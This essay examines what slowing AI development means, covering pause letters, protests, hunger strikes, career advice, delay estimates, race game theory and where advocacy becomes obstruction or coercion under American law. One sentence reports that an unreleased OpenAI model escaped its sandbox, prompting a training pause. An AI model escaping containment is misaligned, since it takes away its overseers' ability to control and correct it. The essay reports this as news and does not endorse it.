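# What counts as slowing down AI development, and where advocacy ends and obstruction begins

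## What people mean by slowing down AI

Slowing down AI means delaying dangerous or general AI progress by reducing, redirecting or halting the work. That work is mostly the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, by a small number of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most people who want to slow it fear that developers will lose control of such systems, or that someone will use them to do great damage, before anyone knows how to prevent it. They disagree a good deal about what to do.

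*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, is the best-known attempt to slow down AI development. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, counts 31,810 signatories. They asked all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. On 22 February 2025, members of a group called Stop AI chained the front door of OpenAI's San Francisco offices shut and sat down in front of it, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*. Both groups wanted AI companies to stop building something, but OpenAI's staff could carry on as before after reading the letter, whereas they couldn't use the door until someone cut the chain.

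### Three meanings

Much of the later discussion goes back to *Let's think about slowing down AI*, an essay by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI is likely to develop. Grace (2022) counted three things as slowing down dangerous AI. The first is slower AI progress in general, which would follow if funding for the whole field fell. The second is a shift of effort away from work that leads more directly to risky outcomes. For example, if researchers grew worried about very large models and moved to other projects, the field might stay as busy as ever but reach the dangerous systems later. The third is a halt to whole categories of work until people can be strongly confident that they are safe, which might never happen for a system that is unsafe by its nature.

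Grace deliberately included actions that are aimed at safety and cause delay only as a side effect. So an engineer who lobbies for compulsory tests before each large training run counts as slowing AI down, even if she would be glad for the tests to be quick.

People who use the same words often want different things. A few days after the 2023 letter, the Future of Life Institute explained in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it was not seeking a ban on all AI research or the withdrawal of products already on the market. The pause it sought is roughly Grace's halt to a category of work, except that the signatories named a minimum period, while Grace named a condition.

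Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, advocates a different kind of slowdown, which he calls "pacing". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly, but that this does not mean halting training. Companies would take enough time to align each model (make it behave as intended) and safeguard it, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. He also announced there that Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks. A user on the forum LessWrong posted the passage under a headline that called the delay a pause, a word Amodei had avoided using for it: *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym,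 2026).

The different terms reflect a disagreement about how much time safety needs. Amodei thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. He also thinks the 2023 pause made little sense when the institute proposed it, because the models of the day were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks a year or two is far too little. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he argued that getting the risk very low will take many years, much longer than the American lead over China, so a slowdown in one country probably can't do it. On that view, the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try very hard for an international deal. It should resume only if the talks fail and China seems set on racing,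 and then as slowly as it can without losing.

### What Grace thought people could do

Grace's essay lists ways people could slow down AI in practice, and most of them are fairly mild. The easiest is to abstain from giving one's career or money to advancing AI. The next is to try to persuade researchers, funders and hardware makers to abstain too, or to help those who already think their work might kill everyone to act together. People can also address the public through demonstrations of dangerous AI behaviour, opinion pieces, television appearances and science fiction, in the hope that a general dislike of the work will affect job choices, company policies and eventually laws.

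Pressure is a separate item because it does not depend on agreement. Grace suggested getting people to stop "even if they don't agree with you" through negotiation, payments, public reproof and "other activistic means", which she did not specify.

The remaining options target what AI research needs. Investors can move money from projects that produce large and poorly understood capabilities to projects that try to understand them. Governments and sellers can restrict compute, the specialised computing power used for training, through rules on production and trade or through choices about whom to supply. Labs can publish less of what helps their rivals, and journals can change what they print. Grace had in mind a precedent from around 1940, when the physicist Leo Szilárd and others tried to keep nuclear research from helping Germany. One of their methods was for authors to send papers to a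 journal, to establish who had made the discovery, and ask it to hold back publication indefinitely. Grace also wanted labs to decide in advance which precautions they would take in which situations, including when they would suspend a line of research.

Nobody on this list blocks entrances or damages equipment. Grace uses the word "obstruction" for regulation and social opposition, both of which she expected to slow AI on net even when poorly targeted. She reasoned that making something run badly takes much less understanding than making it run well.

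### Why people avoided the subject

Grace wrote the essay because the people around her, many of whom believed that AI might end humanity, would hardly discuss delaying it. They were willing to say only that people shouldn't speed it up. As she said herself, this is one person's account of one community, but she collected the reasons people gave her, and some were serious.

The writer Scott Alexander set out three objections to slowing down AI. A slowdown urged by people who care about safety would mostly slow the United States and the more careful companies, and let reckless developers take the lead. Coordinating the whole world looks close to impossible. Campaigning against AI research would alienate the researchers, whose goodwill the safety community needed. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expected regulation to fail because voters and politicians like jobs and cures. He also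 expected that trying to regulate AI would turn AI researchers into enemies.

Grace answered the first point with simple models of a race, in which it is far from obvious that a careful developer should hurry. She answered the worry about goodwill by saying that many AI researchers share the fear. The median researcher in the survey she cited put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 5 to 10%. She argued that asking such people for caution is a way of cooperating with them, and that the fact that they might retaliate is a reason to be careful but doesn't show that asking betrays them.

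Other motives had less to do with argument. Some people hoped that advanced AI would arrive in time to lengthen their own lives. Some disliked sounding like Luddites, disliked conflict, or found building a mind too interesting to oppose. The phrase "slowing down AI" also put people off. Grace observed that it made them think of industrial sabotage or terrorism, when they could have been thinking of lobbying labs to agree on when to hold a model back. Someone who pictures sabotage quickly and reasonably drops the subject, and so doesn't consider the lobbying either. Grace titled her reply "Restraint is not terrorism, usually", conceding that there are exceptions.

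She also thought people were wrong to find restraint radical. Societies have held back nuclear power, genetically modified food and human cloning out of concern for safety or ethics. In the 1970s molecular biologists organised a temporary moratorium on certain experiments with recombinant DNA. These examples show that delay is possible, but one of Grace's own cases suggests it can do harm. By her account, the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A for about three decades, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year.

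In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown, but left open whether to use them. By September, researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were warning the public under their own names. *Gambling with our lives* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Irish Times, quotes one campaigner describing "a bit of a dam break".

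### Who is trying to slow it

PauseAI, a volunteer group that began in the Netherlands in 2023, campaigns for an international pause on training the most powerful systems and uses only lawful protest and lobbying. Stop AI, the group that chained OpenAI's door, works from the East Bay, near San Francisco, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in Berkeley, worked for most of its history on the technical problem of controlling advanced AI. It now argues for an international halt to developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

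Local opponents of data centres, the buildings that house AI's computers, usually object to noise, water use, loss of land or higher electricity bills, and many have no opinion about AI risk. They may still delay AI more than people who are deliberately trying to slow it down.

Governments, unlike campaigners, can make a halt binding. The Irish Times reported that members of the US Congress on both the left and the right, including independent senator Bernie Sanders and Republican senator Josh Hawley, have called for investigations and regulation.

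AI companies can also slow their own development. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Along with its six-week delay, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research into making later models more capable, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*.

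### Advocacy, coercion, obstruction, civil disobedience, sabotage

Five terms cover most of what these people do, or might do.

- *Advocacy* is trying to change what others decide by argument, appeal, lawful pressure or public procedure.
- *Coercion* is getting compliance by threatening harm or by removing the other person's ability to choose.
- *Obstruction* is physically or technically preventing work that others are legally entitled to do.
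- *Civil disobedience* is open, conscientious lawbreaking meant to change a law, policy or practice.
- *Sabotage* is deliberately damaging or impairing property, systems or work in order to stop it, usually in secret.

The terms overlap. Chaining OpenAI's door was obstruction, but it can also reasonably be called civil disobedience, because the protesters sat beside the chain in full view for reasons of conscience. The police told them they could keep protesting from the public pavement a few feet away, which would have been advocacy.

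Under this definition, obstruction means preventing someone from doing what they are legally entitled to do. A resident who persuades a planning board to refuse a permit for a data centre stops its construction as effectively as a physical blockade would, but this isn't obstruction because the developer had no right to build without the permit.

Coercion is harder to distinguish from advocacy. It hurts a researcher when her friends call her work reckless, and she may quit because she fears more criticism. Their pressure still counts as advocacy as long as it is lawful and the decision remains hers, though the distinction is less clear when criticism becomes a campaign against one person. Laws also coerce, because the state enforces them with penalties. Someone who campaigns for a statutory moratorium is therefore advocating coercion. Most people accept this when a legislature imposes the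 moratorium through a fair procedure, but they wouldn't accept a private individual locking researchers out of their lab.

### Six questions to ask of any action

1. Does it delay anything? What counts is the counterfactual delay: how much later a capability arrives because of the action, after allowing for work that developers move elsewhere or catch up on.
2. Does it leave the other side a choice?
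3. Do the people who do it act openly, so that others can answer them and hold them responsible?
4. Is it lawful?
5. Whom does it harm, and can anyone undo the harm? A cut chain costs very little and an injury may be permanent. Delay can do harm too. Amodei, who expects AI to speed up medicine, lost his father to a disease that became curable a few years later.
6. Who authorised it? A legislature, a court and a company's board each have some authority to decide for others. A handful of activists has much less, however good its reasons.

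The fourth question doesn't settle the others, because an action can be legal or legitimate without being both. (An action is legitimate, roughly, if the people who take it have good enough reasons and the standing to act on them.) Suppose the heads of the leading American AI companies agreed to train nothing new for six months and used the time for safety work. Any one of them could lawfully do this alone, but antitrust law exists to prevent this sort of agreement among competitors. The companies feared this problem, according to two people with knowledge of the matter cited in The Irish Times article. Amodei, too, has called some forms of coordination "legally challenging" and said that they will need government support.

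People who take the risks of AI seriously may well think that an agreement among leading AI companies to pause for six months of safety work is legitimate, whether or not it is legal. Skeptics will point out that competitors who agree to hold back have often done so at their customers' expense, and that a pause might benefit the companies already ahead. A court could rule on whether the agreement was legal without deciding whether the safety work justified the delay, or whether a few chief executives should make that choice for everyone else.

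## Working out whether an action delays anything

Disrupting an AI company is much easier than delaying frontier AI. A blocked entrance like the one at OpenAI keeps people out of a building for a while, but training runs continue in data centres elsewhere and engineers can work from home. A company is delayed if its next model arrives later than it would have, as Anthropic's did when it put off pretraining by six weeks. Delaying the frontier means that a capability first appears later, whichever developer produces it. If OpenAI or Google DeepMind would have got there first anyway, Anthropic's six weeks don't directly delay the frontier.

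### A rough estimate

A simple formula gives the direct delay to the frontier:

D = f × t × (1 − s)

D is the delay, and f is the share of frontier inputs, such as compute and researchers' time, that the action stops. The stop lasts for time t, and developers make up a share s of the lost inputs elsewhere.

Suppose a year-long moratorium on data centres holds up 2% of the compute that frontier developers planned to use, and they find half of it elsewhere. Then D = 0.02 × 12 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.12 months, so the moratorium delays AI by about 3.6 days. If instead a government stopped developers with 80% of frontier inputs for six months, and others made up a quarter of the loss, the delay would be 3.6 months. The numbers are illustrative, and the formula assumes that progress is proportional to inputs.

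The hardest number to estimate is usually s. It is probably high for a single building site, because a developer can build in another county. It is lower for advanced chips, which only a handful of companies make. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) relies on this small number of suppliers when he argues for hard caps on the compute anyone may use to train or run AI. Governments could enforce the caps through the few companies in the chip supply chain, and a developer trying to evade them would have few other suppliers.

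### What a month is worth

Whether a delay of 3.6 days or 3.6 months matters depends on how fast AI is improving. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures this with the time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they grow about 21% in a month (2^(1/3.6) ≈ 1.21). If the best model today has a horizon of 20 hours, the best model a month from now should have one of about 24 hours, and a one-month delay would postpone that gain by a month. The 3.6-day delay in the moratorium example corresponds to about 2% growth, or half an hour on a 20-hour horizon.

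The doubling time seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%. The horizons were less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The meaning of the doubling time is less clear. According to Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, equal multiples of task length are not equal steps in difficulty. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Performance on test tasks also differs from performance on ordinary work. The best public models reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks, but OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports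 that the company's agents succeeded on only 46% of its own two-to-four-hour research tasks in October. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from company data like this that METR's trend badly overstates progress on real work. If so, a month of delay costs developers less useful capability than 21% suggests. Still, AI is getting better at real work, since OpenAI's agents had succeeded on only 23% of those tasks in March.

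### When progress is not proportional to inputs

The best argument for proportionality is about growth rates. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model in which the time horizon depends on training compute and algorithms, and better algorithms depend on compute for experiments. Because the time horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, the model implies that halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. They checked part of the theory on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share training methods. The expected relationship held reasonably well over about four orders of magnitude of compute, though it flattened a little at the top.

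They then used OpenAI's own projections, in which its compute grows more slowly from about 2028. AI that succeeds at month-long tasks half the time then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. A lasting cut to compute growth can therefore add up to years of delay, whereas under the moratorium in the example, developers lose some compute once.

The model leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up AI research enough to drive progress without much more compute. This matters more now than it did in 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on weeks of looking at internal data. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la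 IA* (2026). METR was confident that faster compute growth was not the cause, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. Outsiders have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

So it matters which input an action removes. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's compute. For those researchers, losing the agents would be about as bad as losing that much compute.

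Limits on compute also leave much research unaffected. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute behind each from the original papers. About half would have been possible under a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, a model from 2019, or under a limit of eight H100 chips. The papers mostly omit failed experiments, so the true requirements were higher, but researchers with little compute would learn to use less. Barnett also found that the compute behind the more demanding innovations was growing about 2.5-fold a year, so a fixed cap would stop more of them over time.

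*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) assumes that research speed rises with the square root of research compute. Under that assumption, the net loss of 1% of compute in the moratorium example slows research by only 0.5%, and the delay falls from 3.6 days to 1.8.

Gan's model also shows how a lab can catch up after a pause. It covers the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which takes 18 months at full speed. Compute doubles every six months whether or not the lab is using it for research, so a lab that pauses research for 12 months at the start resumes with four times the compute it had. The next milestone arrives 12 months late but, by Gan's formula, the last arrives only about five months late. These results depend on assumed numbers, many of them judgments by the AI Futures Project,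 but they show why the length of a pause can be a poor guide to how long it delays the most dangerous systems.

### Indirect effects

An action may also change a law, change what people consider acceptable, or turn people against the cause. These effects can easily outweigh the direct delay. If a law would delay the frontier by a year, a campaign that raises its chance of passing by one percentage point adds an expected delay of 0.12 months, the same as in the moratorium example. A campaign that angers people enough to lower that chance by one point cancels out the moratorium's expected delay. These probabilities are guesses, so people can easily pick ones that favour what they already wanted to do.

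The *Pacing the Frontier* letter caused no direct delay, since the employees who signed it went on working. IFP, a Washington think tank, cited the letter at the start of a set of recommendations on AI research. One recommendation is for the United States to use its talks with China to develop joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify them. If that recommendation has any effect, the letter may have contributed, though it would be hard to work out how much.

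Grace thought that a norm against risky AI research could influence even people who don't share the concern, and that different places could adopt similar rules without any central agreement. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also argues that early government limits set a precedent and teach officials and auditors how to run stricter ones later. The backlash that Steven Byrnes feared would have the opposite effect, and reckless-looking actions seem more likely to provoke it.

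### Could delay backfire?

Some people think slowing AI down could make things worse. One reason is displacement, Scott Alexander's worry that reckless developers would take the lead. Frontier AI might still arrive a little later, but those developers would control it. In Gan's model of competing labs, from the companion paper *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), restraint by one lab achieves much less than a rule that binds them all.

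How much this matters depends on who can take over. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American development halted, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models and algorithms. So a pause in the United States would slow China down as well. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also notes that a short domestic pause could work because most frontier development is American. Neither argument supports a long pause by one country. On the AI Futures Project's figures, the United States would have to resume development after about a year or give up its lead.

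The other common worry is overhang. If companies stop training but chips keep accumulating, someone can use them all when the pause ends and advance very quickly. The AI Futures Project, which favours an international slowdown, calls such compute "dry tinder" and admits that it could make the end of an agreement dangerous. In Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start of a mutual pause, but under six after both sides had complied for two years. Gan assumes the 12 months, but the fall shows how a long pause could become harder to keep. Limiting chip production or data centre construction avoids much of this problem because it reduces the compute available later.

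Whether a jump after a pause is more dangerous than steady progress depends on what causes the danger. Gan distinguishes the danger of having a powerful model in use, which grows with time, from the danger of advancing to a stronger one. He assumes that the danger of advancing depends on how far developers go, not how fast. On that assumption, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 70%, even if nobody learns anything about safety in the meantime, because the lab spends longer with a fairly safe early model and less time with the dangerous later ones. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the risk because the model in use by then is more dangerous. If speed itself makes each advance riskier, which is quite plausible, even the early pause could raise the risk.

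What people do with the extra time also matters. Gan modelled a rule that reserves most compute for customers and safety research, which stretches the 18 months to 30. If the safety research achieves nothing, the rule raises the probability of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points, because people spend longer with each dangerous model. Under ten other sets of assumptions about how safety research works, similar rules lowered the probability by 15 to 71 points.

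### Grace's race game

The displacement argument rests on the idea that others will build dangerous AI anyway, so one may as well build it first. Grace examined this with a simple game. Two players each have 10 units of wealth, and each chooses whether to build advanced AI. Building costs 1. If either builds, there is a probability p of doom, in which case both players lose 10. If they survive and only one has built, the builder takes the other's 10. If both have built, neither takes anything.

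The table gives one player's expected payoff.

| | The rival builds | The rival holds off |
|---|---|---|
| The player builds | −1 − 10p | 9 − 20p |
| The player holds off | −10 | 0 |

The top right entry is −1 for building, plus 10 × (1 − p) for the prize if all goes well, minus 10p for the loss if it doesn't. At a 50% chance of doom (p = 0.5), the total is −1, so building alone loses on average.

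If the rival holds off, building is the better choice when 9 − 20p is greater than 0, or when p is below 45%. If the rival builds, building is the better choice when −1 − 10p is greater than −10, or when p is below 90%. So below 45%, each side should build regardless of what the other does. This is an ordinary arms race, and both sides end up worse off than if neither had built. Above 90%, neither should build regardless of what the other does. Between 45% and 90%, each should do what it expects the other to do, and both would be better off holding off than building.

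Restraint can be fragile in the middle range, because a player rarely knows what the rival will do. At a 50% chance of doom, building has the better expected payoff once the player thinks the rival is more than 20% likely to build. At a 70% chance of doom, that threshold is about 71%. Convincing both sides that the danger is greater therefore makes restraint much less fragile, as does any way of checking what the other side is doing.

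Grace says she made up the payoffs, and the thresholds are sensitive to them. In her game, doom is no worse than losing one's wealth to a rival, but most people would consider extinction far worse. If doom counted as a loss of 100, the lower threshold would fall from 45% to about 8%, which is within the range that the median researcher in her survey gave for human extinction. The upper threshold would stay at 90%. The game also assumes that a second builder adds no danger, so once the rival is building, holding off doesn't make anyone safer. That assumption seems wrong for a real race, where competition can push both sides to take fewer precautions.

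The thresholds also depend on the size of the prize, and would fall to about 27% and 80% if the winner took only 5 units. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which uses a more detailed model of two states, similarly found that a smaller advantage for the winner makes a mutual pause stable in more cases. Moderate uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible has the same effect in that model, because neither side can be sure that racing would win it anything.

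A more serious objection is that the two sides may not agree on p. Suppose one puts it at 10% and the other at 60%. The first will build regardless. If the second expects this, it should build too, even though it thinks doom is more likely than not. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that the least cautious actor may determine the outcome when developers disagree about what is safe. Officials who fear falling behind might also knowingly accept a double-digit risk of losing control. A real race also has more than two entrants, which makes it more likely that at least one is an optimist.

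Grace also tried a model in which each side divides its effort between safety and capabilities, and some of the safety work helps the other side. In one example, AI that nobody has aligned has only a 7% chance of causing doom, and the rival does no safety work. A side that puts all its effort into safety has no chance of winning, but this is still its best choice, because half of its safety work carries over to the rival, and losing to a safer rival is better than winning with an unsafe system. This result depends heavily on the rival using the research. Some of Grace's friends doubted that it would, and also thought a rival might do worse things with a system it could control. Grace thinks her models probably aren't very good, but are better than the intuition that one must race.

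## Persuasion, public blame and career advice, and when speech loses protection

Most campaigners have no say over whether anyone trains a new model, so they try to influence the people who do, along with those people's customers, friends and governments. Any delay happens because someone decides differently. Campaigners' methods range from signing a letter to denouncing individual engineers, and American law protects nearly all of these methods.

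### Letters, marches, fasts and boycotts

An open letter puts very little pressure on anyone. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. So did Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, according to Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*. Their companies kept training larger models. Campaigners can still quote the statement to anyone who calls the fear of extinction eccentric.

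Stop the AI Race, a protest group led by the former AI researcher Michaël Trazzi, has a single demand, which is that the head of every major lab publicly commit to pausing frontier development if every other major lab credibly does the same. The group brought nearly 200 people to the offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in March 2026, according to Futurism's *Protestors Outside Anthropic Warn of AI That Keeps Improving Itself*. About 400 marched on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in July, according to Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026). The demand fits the middle range of Grace's race game, where each side would hold off if it trusted the other to. It also commits each lab to fairly little, since one major lab's refusal anywhere in the world would release all the others. When an interviewer raised a collective pause in January, Hassabis gave a hesitant yes ("I think so").

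Pull The Plug, a British group with about 300 members, protests by interrupting people. Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug* describes activists unfurling a banner at a London dinner where an Nvidia executive was speaking, and shouting until people wrestled them out of the door. One of them said she wanted to make executives "feel uncomfortable and get some answers". Disrupting a dinner doesn't delay chip production, and the main audience was online. A clip of another member's impassioned speech at an AI conference got 153,000 likes on Instagram.

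Hunger strikers pressure a company by harming themselves. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, who helped found Stop AI, began a fast outside Anthropic's headquarters and lived on vitamins and electrolytes for 30 days. Trazzi fasted outside Google DeepMind's London office. *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026) reports that both fasts got press coverage but neither company responded. In November 2026 Elliot Callender started another fast outside Anthropic. *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis) reports that Callender's demands include an end to recursive self-improvement (using AI to build better AI) and to all training. Callender also wants Anthropic to spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty.

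A fast is not clearly coercive, since the striker threatens harm only to the striker and the company can ignore it. If the executives give in because seeing someone starve makes them think harder about what they are doing, the striker has persuaded them. Callender seems to have also wanted to put pressure on the company's reputation, as a boycott does, remarking that a fast of more than 40 days would be "bad press for Anthropic", according to Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*. A fast comes closest to coercion when the striker vows to die unless the other side gives in. Callender made no such vow, and named a deterioration in health as one reason to stop.

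Boycotts reduce developers' revenue. QuitGPT, whose members joined the March demonstration, urges people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. The share of lost inputs that developers replace (s in the formula for direct delay) is likely to be high, because a customer who moves from ChatGPT to Claude or Gemini still pays for frontier AI. A boycott of all frontier models would avoid this problem, but it would require much more of participants.

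### Whether to work at an AI company

Much of the argument about careers is between people who agree that AI could be catastrophic. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on how to do good with their careers, sums up its position as "it's complicated". Its article *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially updated in August 2024) recommends some jobs at these companies and warns readers off others.

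One reason to join a frontier company is that a safety researcher there can work with stronger models, more compute and better-informed colleagues than one outside. Security staff can protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from thieves. A responsible company might also set an example for others. 80,000 Hours thinks Anthropic's 2023 policy on scaling up safely influenced similar frameworks at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, argues that some ways of reducing risk are open only to a competitive frontier company. (His wife is Anthropic's president, so he has a large financial stake in its success.) And if the leading companies are going to build frontier systems, someone there has to know how to align them.

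The case against working at an AI company is that most of the work speeds AI up. 80,000 Hours accepts this for the overwhelming majority of roles, including many in marketing and fundraising. It thinks a reasonable rule of thumb is to avoid work whose main effects include bringing transformative AI closer. It also worries that colleagues may gradually talk a new employee out of her concerns, and that a pay package that rewards staying makes it hard to leave. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it.

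The essay *Several promising software engineers have asked me* advises all of those engineers against working at AI labs. It rejects safety jobs too, arguing that most safety work at the labs enables or excuses further scaling. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model towards the answers people rated highly. Researchers developed it partly as an alignment method, and it made chatbots good enough to sell. The essay recommends policy groups and independent safety organisations instead. Remmelt takes a similar view in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*. 80,000 Hours replied that lab work, even outside safety, can be the best step for some of its readers.

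Both sides have to deal with replaceability, the argument that if one engineer declines the job, another will take it. If the company's second choice is 90% as productive, the company loses a tenth of one engineer's output. 80,000 Hours thinks the argument is weak, because high salaries and hurried hiring suggest that good people are scarce. A second choice who would otherwise have worked at a rival lab also leaves a gap there. Someone who thinks a job is harmful also has an ordinary moral reason not to do it, even if it will get done anyway.

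The two sides, then, disagree less than they seem to about ordinary engineering jobs. They disagree mainly about safety jobs, and that disagreement depends on whether a given piece of research makes a dangerous system safer or mainly makes it easier to sell. Nobody has a good way of measuring this. It is also unclear how far the 2024 advice still holds now that AI does so much of the research. An engineer's decision to stay away may matter less than before, or much more if the companies are short of people who can direct the AI agents.

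Some campaigners also ask existing staff to leave. Marchers in San Francisco urged employees of OpenAI and Anthropic to quit and press for internationally agreed limits, according to Mediafax's *„Extincția este pe masă”*. A well-publicised resignation can also influence many other people. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He urged researchers at the labs to "call for different conditions", according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed that the belief was sincere, according to Fortune (2026). PauseAI had been getting about 100 new volunteers a week, and that week it got 681. Coxon's resignation doesn't account for the whole increase, because frightening news about AI agents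 had already raised the numbers.

### Geoffrey Miller's case for stigma

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, thinks warnings about AI are too polite. He argues that people pass moral judgment on other people much more readily than on incentives or arms races. A parent who said that a stranger was endangering her children, but objected to any criticism of the stranger, would convince nobody that the danger was real. Similarly, campaigners who accuse AI companies of risking everyone's lives and then treat the staff as friends don't seem to mean it.

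Miller wants people to denounce and ostracise those who lead, fund, staff or defend the AI industry, including safety staff at the companies. He would call them evil. Once they felt ashamed, they could redeem themselves by resigning, telling the public what they had seen and joining the opposition. He accepts that this would polarise people, but he thinks that a decade of friendly conversation achieved nothing while salaries rose, and that stigma can only work if it is applied in time.

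Stigma could plausibly slow hiring. If taking a job means losing friends, some people will turn it down and others will want more money. But the people who care most about stigma are probably those who already worry about AI, so they would leave first. A company could end up developing AI somewhat more slowly but considerably less carefully.

Others who share Miller's fears have objected to the word "evil". They say that people can stop doing work that has been called evil, but that being called evil themselves makes it harder for them to change their minds gradually. The accusation is also hard to take back, and an apology isn't enough from someone who has helped to ostracise a person and turns out to be wrong. An alignment researcher at OpenAI, one of the people Miller wants to shame, told him that the tactic wouldn't work. After the discussion turned to the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann,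 the researcher said the comparison made the people drawing it less appealing to talk to. This is one person's reaction, but Miller's plan depends on how people like that researcher react.

In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, the AI blogger Zvi would drop the words "evil" and "murderer" even where the speaker thinks they are accurate. He thinks such words persuade few people and carry too much risk. Miller could answer that milder words haven't persuaded enough people either. Neither has much evidence about AI researchers in particular, though Zvi's approach has the advantage of being easier to reverse if it proves wrong.

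### When pressure becomes coercion

Someone who tells an engineer that her car will burn unless she resigns is coercing her, even if he doesn't intend to carry out the threat. Protest at someone's home can have a similar effect without an explicit threat. Protesters outside an office are addressing the company, but if they gather outside an engineer's house at night, they show her that they know where her children live. Her family didn't choose her job, and they can't get away from the protest by going home.

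Deception removes choice less visibly. Suppose a campaigner sends applicants a forged memo saying that a lab has frozen hiring, and they withdraw. They have based their decision on false information, even though nobody frightened or blocked them. An invented safety scandal would mislead them in the same way, and would also give the lab a good reason to dismiss the next real scandal.

American courts use the word "coerce" more loosely, and have held that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, covers much social pressure that its targets would call coercive. In *Organization for a Better Austin v. Keefe* (1971), campaigners accused an estate agent of frightening white residents into selling as Black families moved in, and handed out leaflets about him in the suburb where he lived. The Supreme Court lifted an order that had stopped the leafleting. But in *Frisby v. Schultz* (1988),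 where anti-abortion protesters had repeatedly picketed a doctor's home in Brookfield, Wisconsin, the Court upheld a local ban on picketing focused on a particular residence, partly because people at home cannot go elsewhere to avoid unwanted speech.

### What American law protects

*Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) supplies the test for incitement. Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, invited a television reporter to film a rally at which hooded men, some of them armed, burned a cross. He said that there might have to be some "revengeance" if the government went on suppressing white people. Ohio convicted him of advocating violence as a means of political reform. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction, holding that a state may punish advocacy of lawbreaking only if

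- the speaker aims to produce lawless action,
- the action is imminent, and
- the speech is likely to produce it.

All three conditions must hold. In *Hess v. Indiana* (1973), police were clearing antiwar demonstrators from a street when Gregory Hess shouted that they would take the street later. The Court overturned his conviction too, because he had at most called for lawbreaking at some indefinite time.

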